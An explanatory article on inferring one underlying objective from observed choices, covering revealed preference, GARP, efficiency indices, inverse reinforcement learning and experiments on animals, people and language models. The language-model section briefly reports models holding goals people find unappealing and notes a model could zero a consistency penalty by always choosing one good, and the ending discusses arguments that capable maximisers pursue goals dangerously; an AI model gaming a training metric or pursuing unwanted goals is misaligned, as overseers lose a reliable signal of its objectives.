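# Inferring a single underlying objective from an agent's observed choices

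## What does it mean to explain choices by one objective?

Explaining behaviour by an objective means naming something the behaviour promotes. For example, a shopper compares prices to save money, and a bird carries twigs to build a nest. Several sciences have turned this everyday practice into a method. They record what an agent (a person, animal, firm or machine) does and ask whether one objective accounts for all of it, and if so, which one. In economics, the modern work began in 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to base the theory of consumer demand on observable choices alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how that programme came to supply tools for inferring people's preferences from their choices. Computer scientists took up a closely related problem in 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement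 Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys. Psychologists have long asked which internal states push an animal towards one thing and away from another.

A simple case shows the difficulty. A mouse with food and water in its cage eats on Monday and ignores the water, then drinks on Tuesday and ignores the food.

The mouse may have a single objective, such as keeping its body in balance, and have chosen differently because it was short of food on Monday and short of water on Tuesday. Or hunger and thirst may be separate drives, internal states that each push the mouse towards a different class of behaviour, and they may take turns in control without anything in the mouse weighing food against water. Or the mouse may have learned a habit of going left when the room smells one way and right when it smells another, and would do so whatever lay at the end. Two days of observation aren't enough to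 tell which account is right.

Longer records of choices help, but less than one might hope. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty hundreds of choices within a single session. Each mouse faced two equally accessible spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. An odour signalled that a reward was available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it got. A mouse that always served its larger need would have alternated regularly once the two needs were equal, while one that fully satisfied one need before turning to the other would have switched once. Instead, the mice ate and drank in long runs, with sudden switches between them. Their choices were not random, and the previous choice predicted the next one better than the size of the needs did.

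That rules out the most obvious single objective, "serve the larger need", but not every single objective. If switching has drawbacks for a mouse, a single objective that accounts for them could produce long runs, but so could two drives that are slow to give way to each other.

Habit is more distinctive in observed behaviour because a habitual response persists even when its outcome loses value. *Investigating habits* describes the classic test, an early experiment by Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and returned the animals to the lever without rewards, so that they could not learn anything new from the result of pressing. Animals that press to get the reward should now press less, and those with limited training did. After extensive training, devaluing the reward no longer made a difference. *Speed/Accuracy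 Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses this contrast as a benchmark for its model of habit. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports the same drop in briefly trained mice that were instead allowed to fill up beforehand on the flavour they had been working for.

The evidence in people is weaker. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that more repetition did not make responding more habitual. The animal result does not always replicate either. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that experimenters can mistake purposeful actions for habits when the procedure fails to make an outcome much less attractive.

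### Utility, reward and policy

Economists and computer scientists have exact definitions of "objective". One is the utility function, which gives each option or outcome a number, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. If the numbers attach to food and water alone, choosing food on Monday requires food to score at least as high as water, and choosing water on Tuesday requires the reverse. Only a tie fits both days, and a tie explains neither choice. Giving numbers to combinations of item and bodily state solves this. For example, food could score 3 and water 1 when the agent is hungry, with the scores swapped when it is thirsty. So far the numbers express only an order, so 300 and 100 would work just as well. Economists have exact tests for whether any such numbering fits a set of choices.

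Sequences of choices require a more elaborate model, because eating now changes the situation in which the mouse will choose next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the states the agent can be in (for the mouse, its hunger, thirst and location), the actions available to it (eat, drink, walk), and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The next state may depend only on the present state and action, so the modeller has to include any earlier history that matters in the state.

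A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. "Drink when thirst exceeds hunger, otherwise eat" is a policy for the mouse, and so is a table giving the probability of each action in each state. For the mice that Richman and colleagues watched, no policy based on hunger and thirst alone would be accurate, because the state would also have to include the last choice. An observer normally sees only part of a policy. The mouse's choices on Monday and Tuesday, for example, show what it does in two states out of a great many.

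A reward function gives a number to each step of behaviour, and the agent is supposed to seek a high total over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Reward and utility are easy to confuse here, since an action can be worth taking although its own reward is poor. Rawat and Rust set out the standard relation, the Bellman equation, which in words is:

value of an action = its immediate reward + discount factor × expected value of the state it leads to

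Say the mouse is standing by the food. Eating brings a reward of 2 and ends the session. Walking to the water takes effort, so it brings a reward of −1, but it lets the mouse drink for a reward of 5 before the session ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating is worth 2 and walking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the mouse walks. An observer who assumed that animals always take the step with the highest immediate reward would conclude that this one enjoys walking. Algorithms that infer a reward function from behaviour have to reverse this calculation to work out from the walking that the mouse is rewarded for drinking.

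### Description and cause

The sentence "this mouse maximises a utility function" can mean two things. The as-if claim is that the mouse chooses as if it were maximising one objective. The causal claim is that one objective inside the mouse produces its choices. Rationalising a set of choices means finding an objective under which they are the best available, and this establishes only the as-if claim. A stock example in economics is the leaves of a tree, which lie roughly as if each had picked the sunniest spot its neighbours left free. This description predicts quite well where the foliage will be dense, even though leaves don't pick their positions. The as-if claim also holds for the mouse with a habit, because its choices are optimal if we assign the highest number to whichever spout the smell triggers it to choose.

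Economists often need no more than this. Their data are mostly records of choices, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in a 2008 defence of what they called "mindless economics", argued that an economic theory has to account only for choices. In a passage that the blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes, they say that no physiological examination can identify a person's aversion to risk and that only choices can reveal it. Economists also study many people at once, and the book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* argues that they need simple, broad models for this, because it is hard to work out how a large group will interact from a detailed neural account of one person.

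Such a model can predict the effects of a policy that has not been tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily and has varied the tax so little that economists cannot tell from past data what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed the outcome under other taxes, which required no theory of how buyers think. The team found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

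It does need the estimated preferences to stay the same when the tax changes, and here the as-if reading runs into difficulty. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. An observer who sees this person only on days without meetings can assign a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. That function fits every observed choice but is wrong about what produces those choices, so it incorrectly predicts coffee on the morning of the next meeting.

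Beliefs cause a similar problem. In another example Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado, and anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's choices badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists must take account of beliefs when they describe the options, but holds that they can still treat preferences as patterns in choice and leave motives out. Beck replies that this brings motives back in, because people believe many things about their options, and an economist can't tell which beliefs belong in the description without knowing which ones motivate the agent. Beck seems to have the stronger argument when the goal is to predict choices in unfamiliar circumstances. An economist who only wants to summarise a stable market can adopt Thoma's view and lose little.

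Psychologists usually want to know what causes a choice. They study individuals, many of them to help a particular person, so it matters a good deal whether someone drinks from thirst, from habit or to calm down. Theories of drives try to identify such causes. Psychology also had a long period of avoiding mental states, under John Watson and B. F. Skinner, but Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, note that the field abandoned this approach long ago, especially after Noam Chomsky's 1959 critique of Skinner.

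There can be a fact about which explanation of an agent's choices is right even when the recorded choices do not reveal it. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List disagree, using an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes the medium apple when the bowl holds a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. The guest may have elaborate preferences about apples that depend on which others are in the bowl, or may just be following a rule of politeness. Both accounts fit these choices, but they lead us to expect different answers if the host asks about them, and they may well predict different choices in situations nobody has observed yet.

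Dietrich and List, and also Beck, favour versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. The role of a preference is to move the agent to act, so on this view an objective can be "inside" an agent without being a conscious thought or a particular spot in the brain. The claim that an objective causes the agent's choices is still demanding, but it can be tested. Richman and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of the neurons they recorded carried information about a mouse's next choice before the odour arrived. When they artificially activated neurons that respond to thirst, mice that had eaten and drunk their fill often began to drink again, and carried on for at least ten seconds after the stimulation stopped. This is good evidence that some inner state steers the choice. However, that state amounts to "now pursuing water" or "now pursuing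 food", and a single objective may or may not govern the switches between them.

Dietrich and List see no reason to expect in advance that the best explanation of behaviour will involve maximising a single function. Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, in which people settle for an option that is good enough, is a coherent alternative, and choosing between the two requires evidence.

### Ends and means

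A single objective can often explain varied behaviour, because agents seek many things only as means. An agent seeks an ultimate goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it leads to something else. (This sense of "ultimate" is separate from the biologist's "ultimate cause", which is an evolutionary explanation.) A mouse whose one ultimate goal is water may press a lever, dig, chase a rival from the spout, or keep still until a cat has gone. These actions look unlike drinking and unlike each other, but each helps the mouse get water in a different situation.

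Chess programs are an extreme case of varied choices explained by one simple objective. Rawat and Rust give the reward function as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that learn from this reward by playing against themselves have reached superhuman strength. Such a program may give up its queen in one game and guard a single pawn in the next, and a spectator who didn't know the reward function could easily think it had many separate aims.

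The Bellman equation distinguishes ends from means. In the earlier example, walking had a reward of −1 and a value of 3.5, so the mouse walked only for what came after. But using the equation requires knowing the reward function, and an observer sees only the walking. Two mice may run to the same corner of a cage, one for the water there and the other for the warmth, and behave identically until somebody moves the water.

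### The Boltzmann choice rule

Most agents are not perfectly regular. A mouse that generally prefers food will sometimes take water in what looks like the same situation, and under a strict rule of maximisation a single exception would refute the preference. Models of choice therefore often assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational: it chooses better options more often but not always. The probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter, beta (β):

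P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b)), where the sum runs over all available options b

With β at zero the agent picks at random. As β grows, it picks the best option almost every time. For two options the sum cancels, and the odds depend only on the difference in value:

P(food) / P(water) = exp(β × [V(food) − V(water)])

Suppose a mouse chooses food over water 8 times in 10. The odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so β times the difference in value equals ln 4, about 1.39. The choices determine this product, but not β or the difference separately. A difference of 1 with a β of 1.39 predicts the same behaviour as a difference of 2.77 with a β of 0.5. So the choices can't distinguish a mouse that slightly prefers food and chooses carefully from one that strongly prefers food but chooses carelessly.

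The formula also doesn't specify where the irregularity comes from. Rawat and Rust show that economists and computer scientists derived it in different ways. In the economists' models, the agent always takes the best option, and its choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. In one line of machine learning, the agent does choose randomly, because the designers add a term to the reward that favours varied behaviour so that the learning program keeps trying all its options.

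When the mice with two spouts are about equally hungry and thirsty, food and water should have about the same value to them, so the rule predicts roughly even odds on every trial. Instead, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. For the rule to produce those odds of more than 9 to 1, β times the difference in value must exceed ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of whatever the mouse chose last. Adding a bonus for repetition to the mouse's utility function makes the rule fit this part of the data. In Richman and colleagues' model, however, repetition has no value to the mouse. The mouse repeats its choices because its internal state, which drifts noisily between food-seeking and water-seeking, tends to stay where it is for a while.

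## When are choices consistent with a single utility function?

The Boltzmann rule can treat almost any exception as noise. Economists first asked a stricter question, with no allowance for noise. Given a list of purchases and the prices at the time of each, is there a utility function under which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford? They can now answer this for any such list using only arithmetic.

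Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. A consistent shopper should never reveal the opposite preference at other prices. This condition compares only two bundles at a time, which is enough when there are only two goods. With three or more, a shopper can avoid every two-way contradiction and still reveal a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids* (2001), credit Hendrik Houthakker (1950) and Sydney Afriat (1967) with conditions that rule out such cycles and are both necessary and sufficient for utility maximisation. In 1982, Hal Varian refined Afriat's result into the form most researchers now test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Unlike Houthakker's version, GARP allows an agent to be indifferent between bundles.

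### GARP and Afriat's theorem

On occasion t, an agent buys the bundle x_t at prices p_t. The cost of any bundle x at those prices is p_t · x, the sum of each quantity times its price.

- The agent directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t, meaning that x_s was affordable when it bought x_t.
- The preference is strict if p_t · x_s < p_t · x_t, because the agent could have bought x_s and spent the change on a little more of everything.
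- GARP holds if no chain of revealed preferences leads back to its start with a strict preference in it.

Suppose two goods have prices of 1 and 2, and an agent buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). This costs 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. Later the prices are 2 and 1, and the agent buys (4, 2), again for 10. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 8, so the first choice implies that the agent strictly prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2), and the second implies the reverse. These choices violate GARP, because no utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

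A different agent faces the same two sets of prices and buys (4, 3) and then (3, 4). Each purchase costs 10, and each time the other bundle would have cost 11. Neither bundle was affordable when the agent bought the other, so no chain could lead back to its start, and GARP holds.

The absence of circles may seem a long way short of having a utility function. Afriat's theorem is that the two amount to the same thing. In the version given by Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, these statements are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

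1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and λ_t for each purchase, with every λ_t above zero, such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
3. Some utility function that increases with the quantity of every good makes each purchase the best available.

The inequalities can be used to find the function. Here u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ_t is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to the agent at the time. Each inequality says that another bundle can have higher utility than the chosen one only if it cost more, and only by as much as the extra money was worth. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so standard software can either find values that satisfy them or establish that none exist. A list of N purchases gives about N² inequalities in 2N unknowns.

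For the agent that bought (2, 4) and (4, 2), the inequalities are u_2 ≤ u_1 − 2λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 2λ_2. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so there is no solution. For the agent that bought (4, 3) and (3, 4), they are u_2 ≤ u_1 + λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 + λ_2. One solution sets both utilities to 10 and both λs to 1. The utility of any bundle x is then the lowest of its caps:

U(x) = min over t of [u_t + λ_t × (p_t · x − p_t · x_t)]

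With a units of the first good and b of the second, this gives U(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b). At the earlier prices a bundle costs a + 2b, so no bundle within a budget of 10 has utility above 10. The bundle (4, 3) has utility exactly 10, so it is a best choice. By the same reasoning, (3, 4) is a best choice at the later prices.

Other functions fit equally well. The inequalities still hold if u_2 is changed to 10.5, which ranks (3, 4) above (4, 3), or to 9.5, which reverses that ranking. The two purchases therefore show that the agent could be maximising a utility function, but not which purchase it prefers.

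Without the assumption that more is better, a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases. Economists often assume further that utility is continuous and concave (mixtures of two equally good bundles are at least as good as either). Krishnamurthy points out that no finite list of purchases can refute these further assumptions. If an increasing utility function fits the list, so does one that is also continuous and concave.

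GARP also requires the same utility function to apply on every occasion. A mouse that is hungry on Monday and thirsty on Tuesday may fail GARP even though nothing is wrong with its choices. An analyst can remove the contradiction by redescribing the goods, for example as "food when hungry". Experimenters usually prevent the problem instead by collecting many choices in one sitting and then carrying out just one of them, picked at random, so that participants don't consume anything between choices.

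### How inconsistent is inconsistent?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one inconsistent choice in fifty can be enough to fail it. In the early 1970s Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how close the choices come to passing. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, defines it by shrinking every budget to a share e of its size, so that x_t counts as revealed preferred to x_s only if p_t · x_s ≤ e × p_t · x_t. Lowering e discards comparisons, beginning with those in which the rejected bundle cost nearly as much as the chosen one. The index is the largest e at which the remaining comparisons contain no contradictions.

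The agent that bought (2, 4) and (4, 2) each time turned down a bundle costing 8 out of a budget of 10. For any e above 0.8, the rejected bundle still costs less than the shrunken budget on both occasions, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the shrunken budget is exactly 8, so neither preference is strict, GARP holds, and the index is 0.8. Economists usually read this as waste of up to 20 per cent, because on each occasion the agent paid 10 when 8 would have bought a bundle that its other choice reveals it prefers.

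The index can understate inconsistency, because removing one link is enough to break a circle. If the rejected bundle had cost 8 on one occasion and 9.9 on the other, the index would be 0.99. If it had cost 8 and exactly 10, the index would be 1 even though GARP fails. Andrews shows that experimenters can avoid this defect by drawing prices at random from a continuous range. The money pump index instead measures how much money a trader could extract from the agent. The trader buys (2, 4) for 8 at the later prices and sells it to the agent for 10 at the earlier ones, then does the reverse with (4, 2), and so makes 4 out of the 20 that the agent spends.

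### Children and a Dutch panel

Harbaugh and colleagues gave 31 second-graders, 42 sixth-graders and 55 economics undergraduates 11 lists of bundles, each made up of bags of crisps and boxes of fruit juice. Participants circled their favourite on every list, had two chances to change their minds, and took home the bundle they chose on one of the lists. For comparison, the researchers simulated a chooser that picks from each list at random, with the same overall frequencies as the participants.

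| Group | Average violations of GARP | Average efficiency index | No violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-graders (about 7) | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth-graders (about 11) | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates (about 21) | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choice | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Even the youngest children did far better than chance, and on this test the ability to choose consistently seems fully developed by age 11. Mathematical ability made no measurable difference.

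Harbaugh and colleagues first used economics graduate students and faculty as their adult comparison group. Most of them picked bundles at the extreme end of each list and explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing contradiction than about which snacks they got. A utility function fits their choices perfectly, but predictions based on it about what they buy at lunch would probably be wrong. Passing GARP therefore supports only the claim that people choose as if they were maximizing a utility function.

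The best-known experiment with adults, published in 2014, involved 1,182 members of a Dutch survey panel representative of the Dutch-speaking population. According to the working-paper version, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times. The computer varied the rate at which points in one account could be exchanged for points in the other. At the end, it picked one round and paid out one of the two accounts, with equal probability, at 25 euro cents a point.

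The efficiency index averaged 0.881, but scores varied widely. The median was 0.930, a quarter of participants scored at least 0.998, and a tenth scored 0.676 or less (Silverman, 2015). Younger, richer and better-educated people were somewhat more consistent. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even when compared with people of similar income, education and occupation. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the index captures a general ability to make good decisions.

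But people can score highly while making very poor decisions. Someone who always puts everything into the first account scores a perfect 1, because the choices maximise "points in the first account". The two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever points in the first cost more, this person gets fewer points for the same odds. Only 29 participants did this or something close to it, but milder versions were common. Choi and colleagues tested for them by adding to each person's record a copy of every choice with the accounts swapped. This should create no contradictions for someone who treats equally likely accounts alike. With the copies added, the average score fell to 0.733.

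### What gambles add

When outcomes are uncertain, an agent's choices must do more than avoid cycles to be consistent with a single utility function. The standard conditions come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It imposes four axioms on an agent's preferences over gambles (lists of outcomes with known probabilities). Completeness means that the agent can compare any two gambles, and transitivity means that its preferences never form a cycle. Continuity means that if the agent ranks one gamble between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that if it prefers gamble A to gamble B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B when the other 70 per cent is the same in both cases.

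An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

If an agent maximises expected utility, its choices between gambles give more information about its utilities than its choices between certain outcomes. Suppose an agent likes mangoes best, then apples, then lemons. Its choices between fruits determine only the order of their utilities. Now suppose the agent is indifferent between an apple for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a mango and a 40 per cent chance of a lemon. If we set the utility of a mango at 1 and that of a lemon at 0, an apple must have a utility of 0.6. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the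 choices now determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

The theorem concerns preferences over every conceivable gamble, and no observer will ever have a record of them all. Economists have since developed tests for finite lists of choices, and people do badly on them. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided budgets among three accounts, only one of which would pay. Participants knew that the second account had a one-third chance of paying, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two.

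Twenty of the 154 participants satisfied GARP, and none satisfied expected utility with equal odds on the three accounts. Allowing other odds made little difference. On a version of the efficiency index adapted to expected utility, only 28.6 per cent of participants came close to the ideal, with scores above 0.9. That share rose to 68.2 per cent when Dembo and colleagues allowed for a dislike of unknown odds.

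The experiment also shows how someone can satisfy GARP and still violate expected utility. A participant might put the most money into the account with known odds even when one of the other two is cheaper, whichever of the two it is. Under expected utility, this makes sense only if each of the unknown probabilities is below one third, which is impossible because they add up to two thirds. A utility function for the three amounts can still fit these choices, but it cannot be an expected utility.

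### The same people in the laboratory and the supermarket

If the efficiency index measures a general ability, people who score well in one setting should score well in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They invited these customers to a field experiment much like the Dutch one, with 22 choices between two accounts. They also added up each customer's meat and vegetable purchases by month over 24 months, and treated these totals as 24 choices between two goods.

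The average index was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. Three other measures of inconsistency, including the money pump index, gave the same result.

Part of the explanation may be that the supermarket score does not measure a stable trait. When Chen and colleagues compared the same shoppers' scores across different pairs of years, the correlations were only between 0.11 and 0.19, and a score this unstable cannot correlate strongly with other measures. Another 302 customers did three kinds of task in the experiment (dividing money between accounts, sharing it with a stranger, and buying ham and tomatoes), and the correlations between their scores on different tasks were between 0.25 and 0.41. The experimental index therefore seems to measure something that carries over from one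 task to another, which is compatible with the Dutch link with wealth. These results give much less support to the idea of a general ability that people also use when shopping.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether each person's choices were more consistent than a random reshuffling of them. They kept the budgets fixed and shuffled the person's spending shares among them. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, 77 per cent of people were more consistent than their reshuffled choices in the experiment, but only 23 per cent were in the supermarket. A shopper who ignored prices from month to month could often get a score similar to the supermarket index of 0.946, so that index is much less impressive than it looks.

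### Animals and the problem of random choice

John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and their co-workers studied animals' choices by giving rats and pigeons a limited number of lever presses as income and varying the amount of food or drink per press as the price. *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1975) found that animals consumed more of whatever became cheaper, although large price changes for essential goods severely disrupted their behaviour. *Demand Curves for Animal Consumers* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1981) confirmed that animals' demand falls as the price rises, even when the experimenters compensate them for the loss of purchasing power.

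In a typical version, an animal lived with one budget for about two weeks. The experimenters then raised the price of one good and added enough presses that the animal could still get its old bundle. Under GARP, the animal should not then buy more of the good whose price rose. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 87 per cent of the rats and 81 per cent of the pigeons consumed less of it, and they note that this test is much less rigorous than the ones given to people.

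An animal can pass a compensated price-change test without noticing prices. Suppose two goods each cost one press per unit, and a rat with 10 presses divides them evenly between two levers out of habit, getting 5 units of each good. The price of one good then doubles, and the rat's allowance rises to 15 presses so that it could still afford 5 units of each. If it keeps dividing its presses evenly, it gets 3.75 units of the more expensive good and 7.5 of the other. Its consumption shifts as the theory predicts, although it still divides its presses by habit. The rat would also pass the full GARP test, because an even split of spending always maximises the product of the two quantities within the budget.

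Alexandre Pastor-Bernier and colleagues (2017) tested preferences more directly in rhesus monkeys. They repeatedly offered the monkeys a choice between two bundles of two liquids and measured how much of one liquid they would give up for more of the other. The preferences they inferred were transitive, although individual choices varied from trial to trial. This is better evidence than a falling demand curve, because a fixed habit of pressing or looking in one direction would not produce stable trade-offs between liquids.

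Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that consumers who pick at random from what they can afford will, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises, because the same money buys less of it. In 1987 Stephen Bronars turned this idea about random choice into a standard check. The researcher simulates random choices on the same budgets and counts how often they violate GARP. A test has power in this sense if random choices usually fail it.

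A GARP test with only two budgets has very little power to detect random choice. In the worked example with prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), a third of the bundles that use up either budget would have cost less than 10 at the other prices. The agent violates GARP only if it chooses from that third on both budgets, so an agent that picks a random point on each budget line passes eight times in nine. Adding budgets that cross one another makes the test much more powerful. With the 11 lists in the children's experiment, random choices passed only 2 per cent of the time, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment only 1.5 per cent of random choosers scored above 0.9 on the index.

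More goods have the opposite effect, which few people would have guessed. One might expect a shopper with fifty goods to weigh up to contradict herself more often than a shopper with two. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, proved that random choices become more likely to pass as the number of goods grows. For a fixed number of purchases, and provided relative prices keep varying, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast:

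share that passes ≥ 1 − C × exp(−c × K)

where K is the number of goods and C and c are positive constants. In Crawford and Tian's illustration with two budgets, adding a third good raises the share from 82 to 95 per cent.

When there are many goods, random choices rarely form a cycle of revealed preferences. In any such cycle, the agent at some step rejects a bundle that it bought on another occasion, when prices relative to income, averaged over all goods, were lower. The rejected bundle is affordable at the higher prices only if it is weighted heavily towards the goods that are relatively cheap at the time. A random division of a budget among two or three goods is often weighted that way. With many goods, nearly all possible divisions spread the money thinly, much as nearly all long runs of coin tosses come out close to half heads, so such a weighting is very rare.

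In simulations with price variation matched to grocery data from Denver, Crawford and Tian found that random choices passed the consistency test more than 90 per cent of the time with 10 purchases of 9 goods. With 50 purchases, the test could detect random choices among a larger number of goods, but with 20 goods they still passed 95 per cent of the time. Dividing the goods into groups helps more. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, random choices almost always pass, but at most 7 per cent do if the test also requires consistency within each of six groups of four. This stricter test assumes that preferences within a group don't depend on what the shopper buys outside it, so a shopper may fail just because they buy different vegetables when cooking fish.

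Real shoppers don't choose at random from all possible bundles, though, and detailed data can make them look very inconsistent. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, used daily barcode records from 1,664 Danish households and found that the households appeared to waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets. Most earlier studies had added up purchases by month and type of food, and found waste of a few per cent. The households bought about eight products per trip out of many thousands, so their spending lacked the thin, even spread that makes random choices pass consistency tests.

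It is hard to say how much of this is waste. A household that buys coffee on Monday doesn't need more on Tuesday, and a test on daily purchases may count that as a contradiction. Crawford and Pless reply that households reporting stress or worry chose more consistently than others in similar circumstances, which would not happen if the inconsistency were merely an artefact of daily data. This reply is only partly convincing, because worried households may also shop at different intervals or keep less food in the cupboard. The gap between a few per cent and a half shows how much the result depends on what the researcher counts as a good and as an occasion.

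### Tests on language models

Language models are convenient subjects for these tests because they can answer thousands of budget questions cheaply and without fatigue. Andrews reviews the results so far. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which shares authors with the supermarket study, gave budget tasks about risk, time, sharing and food to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. The tasks had enough power to rule out random choice, but they involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and Andrews suggests that richer tasks would be more demanding. The result also depends on the prompt. A 2025 study by Wen found that models became considerably less consistent when told to answer as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology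 expert.

Evidence on gambles is more divided. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of language models and found that larger models mostly conformed to expected utility, in some cases with goals that most people would find unappealing. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, though fewer when models reasoned more before answering. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) varied the details of the choices and still found a good deal of incoherence. Andrews considers the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding contested. The 2026 results suggest that a utility function fitted to one set of choices may be worse at predicting choices with different wording or details than the original fit implied.

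Andrews also proposes using such tests in training, with a penalty equal to 1 minus the efficiency index. Computing the penalty requires no human judgement about which answers are right, but Andrews stresses that, for the same reason, it does nothing to make a model's objective good. A model could reduce the penalty to zero by always putting the whole budget into one good, as the economics faculty did.

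Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, doubt that the efficiency index is a good target, because scores are sensitive to the design of the task. They instead trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, further on the purchases of 40,000 simulated agents that all satisfied GARP. They then used it to forecast the choices of the same 154 people that Dembo and colleagues studied. The extra training reduced the error by 31 per cent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 per cent over the next 5 to 15 choices. Only 20 of these people satisfied GARP over all 50 of their budgets, so predictions improved even though most of the people did not fit the assumption behind the training data. The comparison with the original model does not show how much of the gain came from the simulated agents' consistency and how much came from training on any agents that respond to prices within a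 budget.

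## If almost any behaviour fits some objective, when does the fit say anything?

Choices can violate GARP because it requires the utility function to rank bundles of goods, and to rank them the same way on every occasion. Without such limits, an observer who has already seen the behaviour can always write down an objective that fits it.

Any policy is optimal under a reward function that gives the agent 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes in its present state and 0 otherwise. A mouse that turns left in the morning, turns right in the afternoon and spins when it smells mint would collect 1 at every step under the reward function built from those habits, and no policy could collect more. The same is true of a mouse that lies still all day, if the reward function is built from lying still.

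The recipe needs a small change when some actions end the session. If eating ends it and walking away prolongs it, the mouse could earn more by breaking the policy once and then collecting 1s for the rest of the session. Giving 0 for following the policy and −1 for any departure fixes this, because the total is then 0 if the mouse always follows the policy and negative if it ever departs from it.

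A reward function built this way is just the policy in a different notation. It predicts nothing, because the observer must already know how the mouse will react to a new smell before assigning that smell a reward.

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a version that also covers agents with memory. It defines utility over the agent's whole history h and its next action a:

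U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Shah was answering the argument that advanced AI will look like a maximiser of expected utility, because a very capable system should avoid choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Such maximisers, the argument continues, pursue goals in ways that may be dangerous. Shah accepts that the system will look like a maximiser but denies that we can infer anything about its goals from this, because a robot that only twitches also maximises expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't help much here, because most of them concern gambles. In a world without chance, they require only that preferences never form a cycle. An observer who sees the agent live through one history can meet that requirement by ranking that history first.

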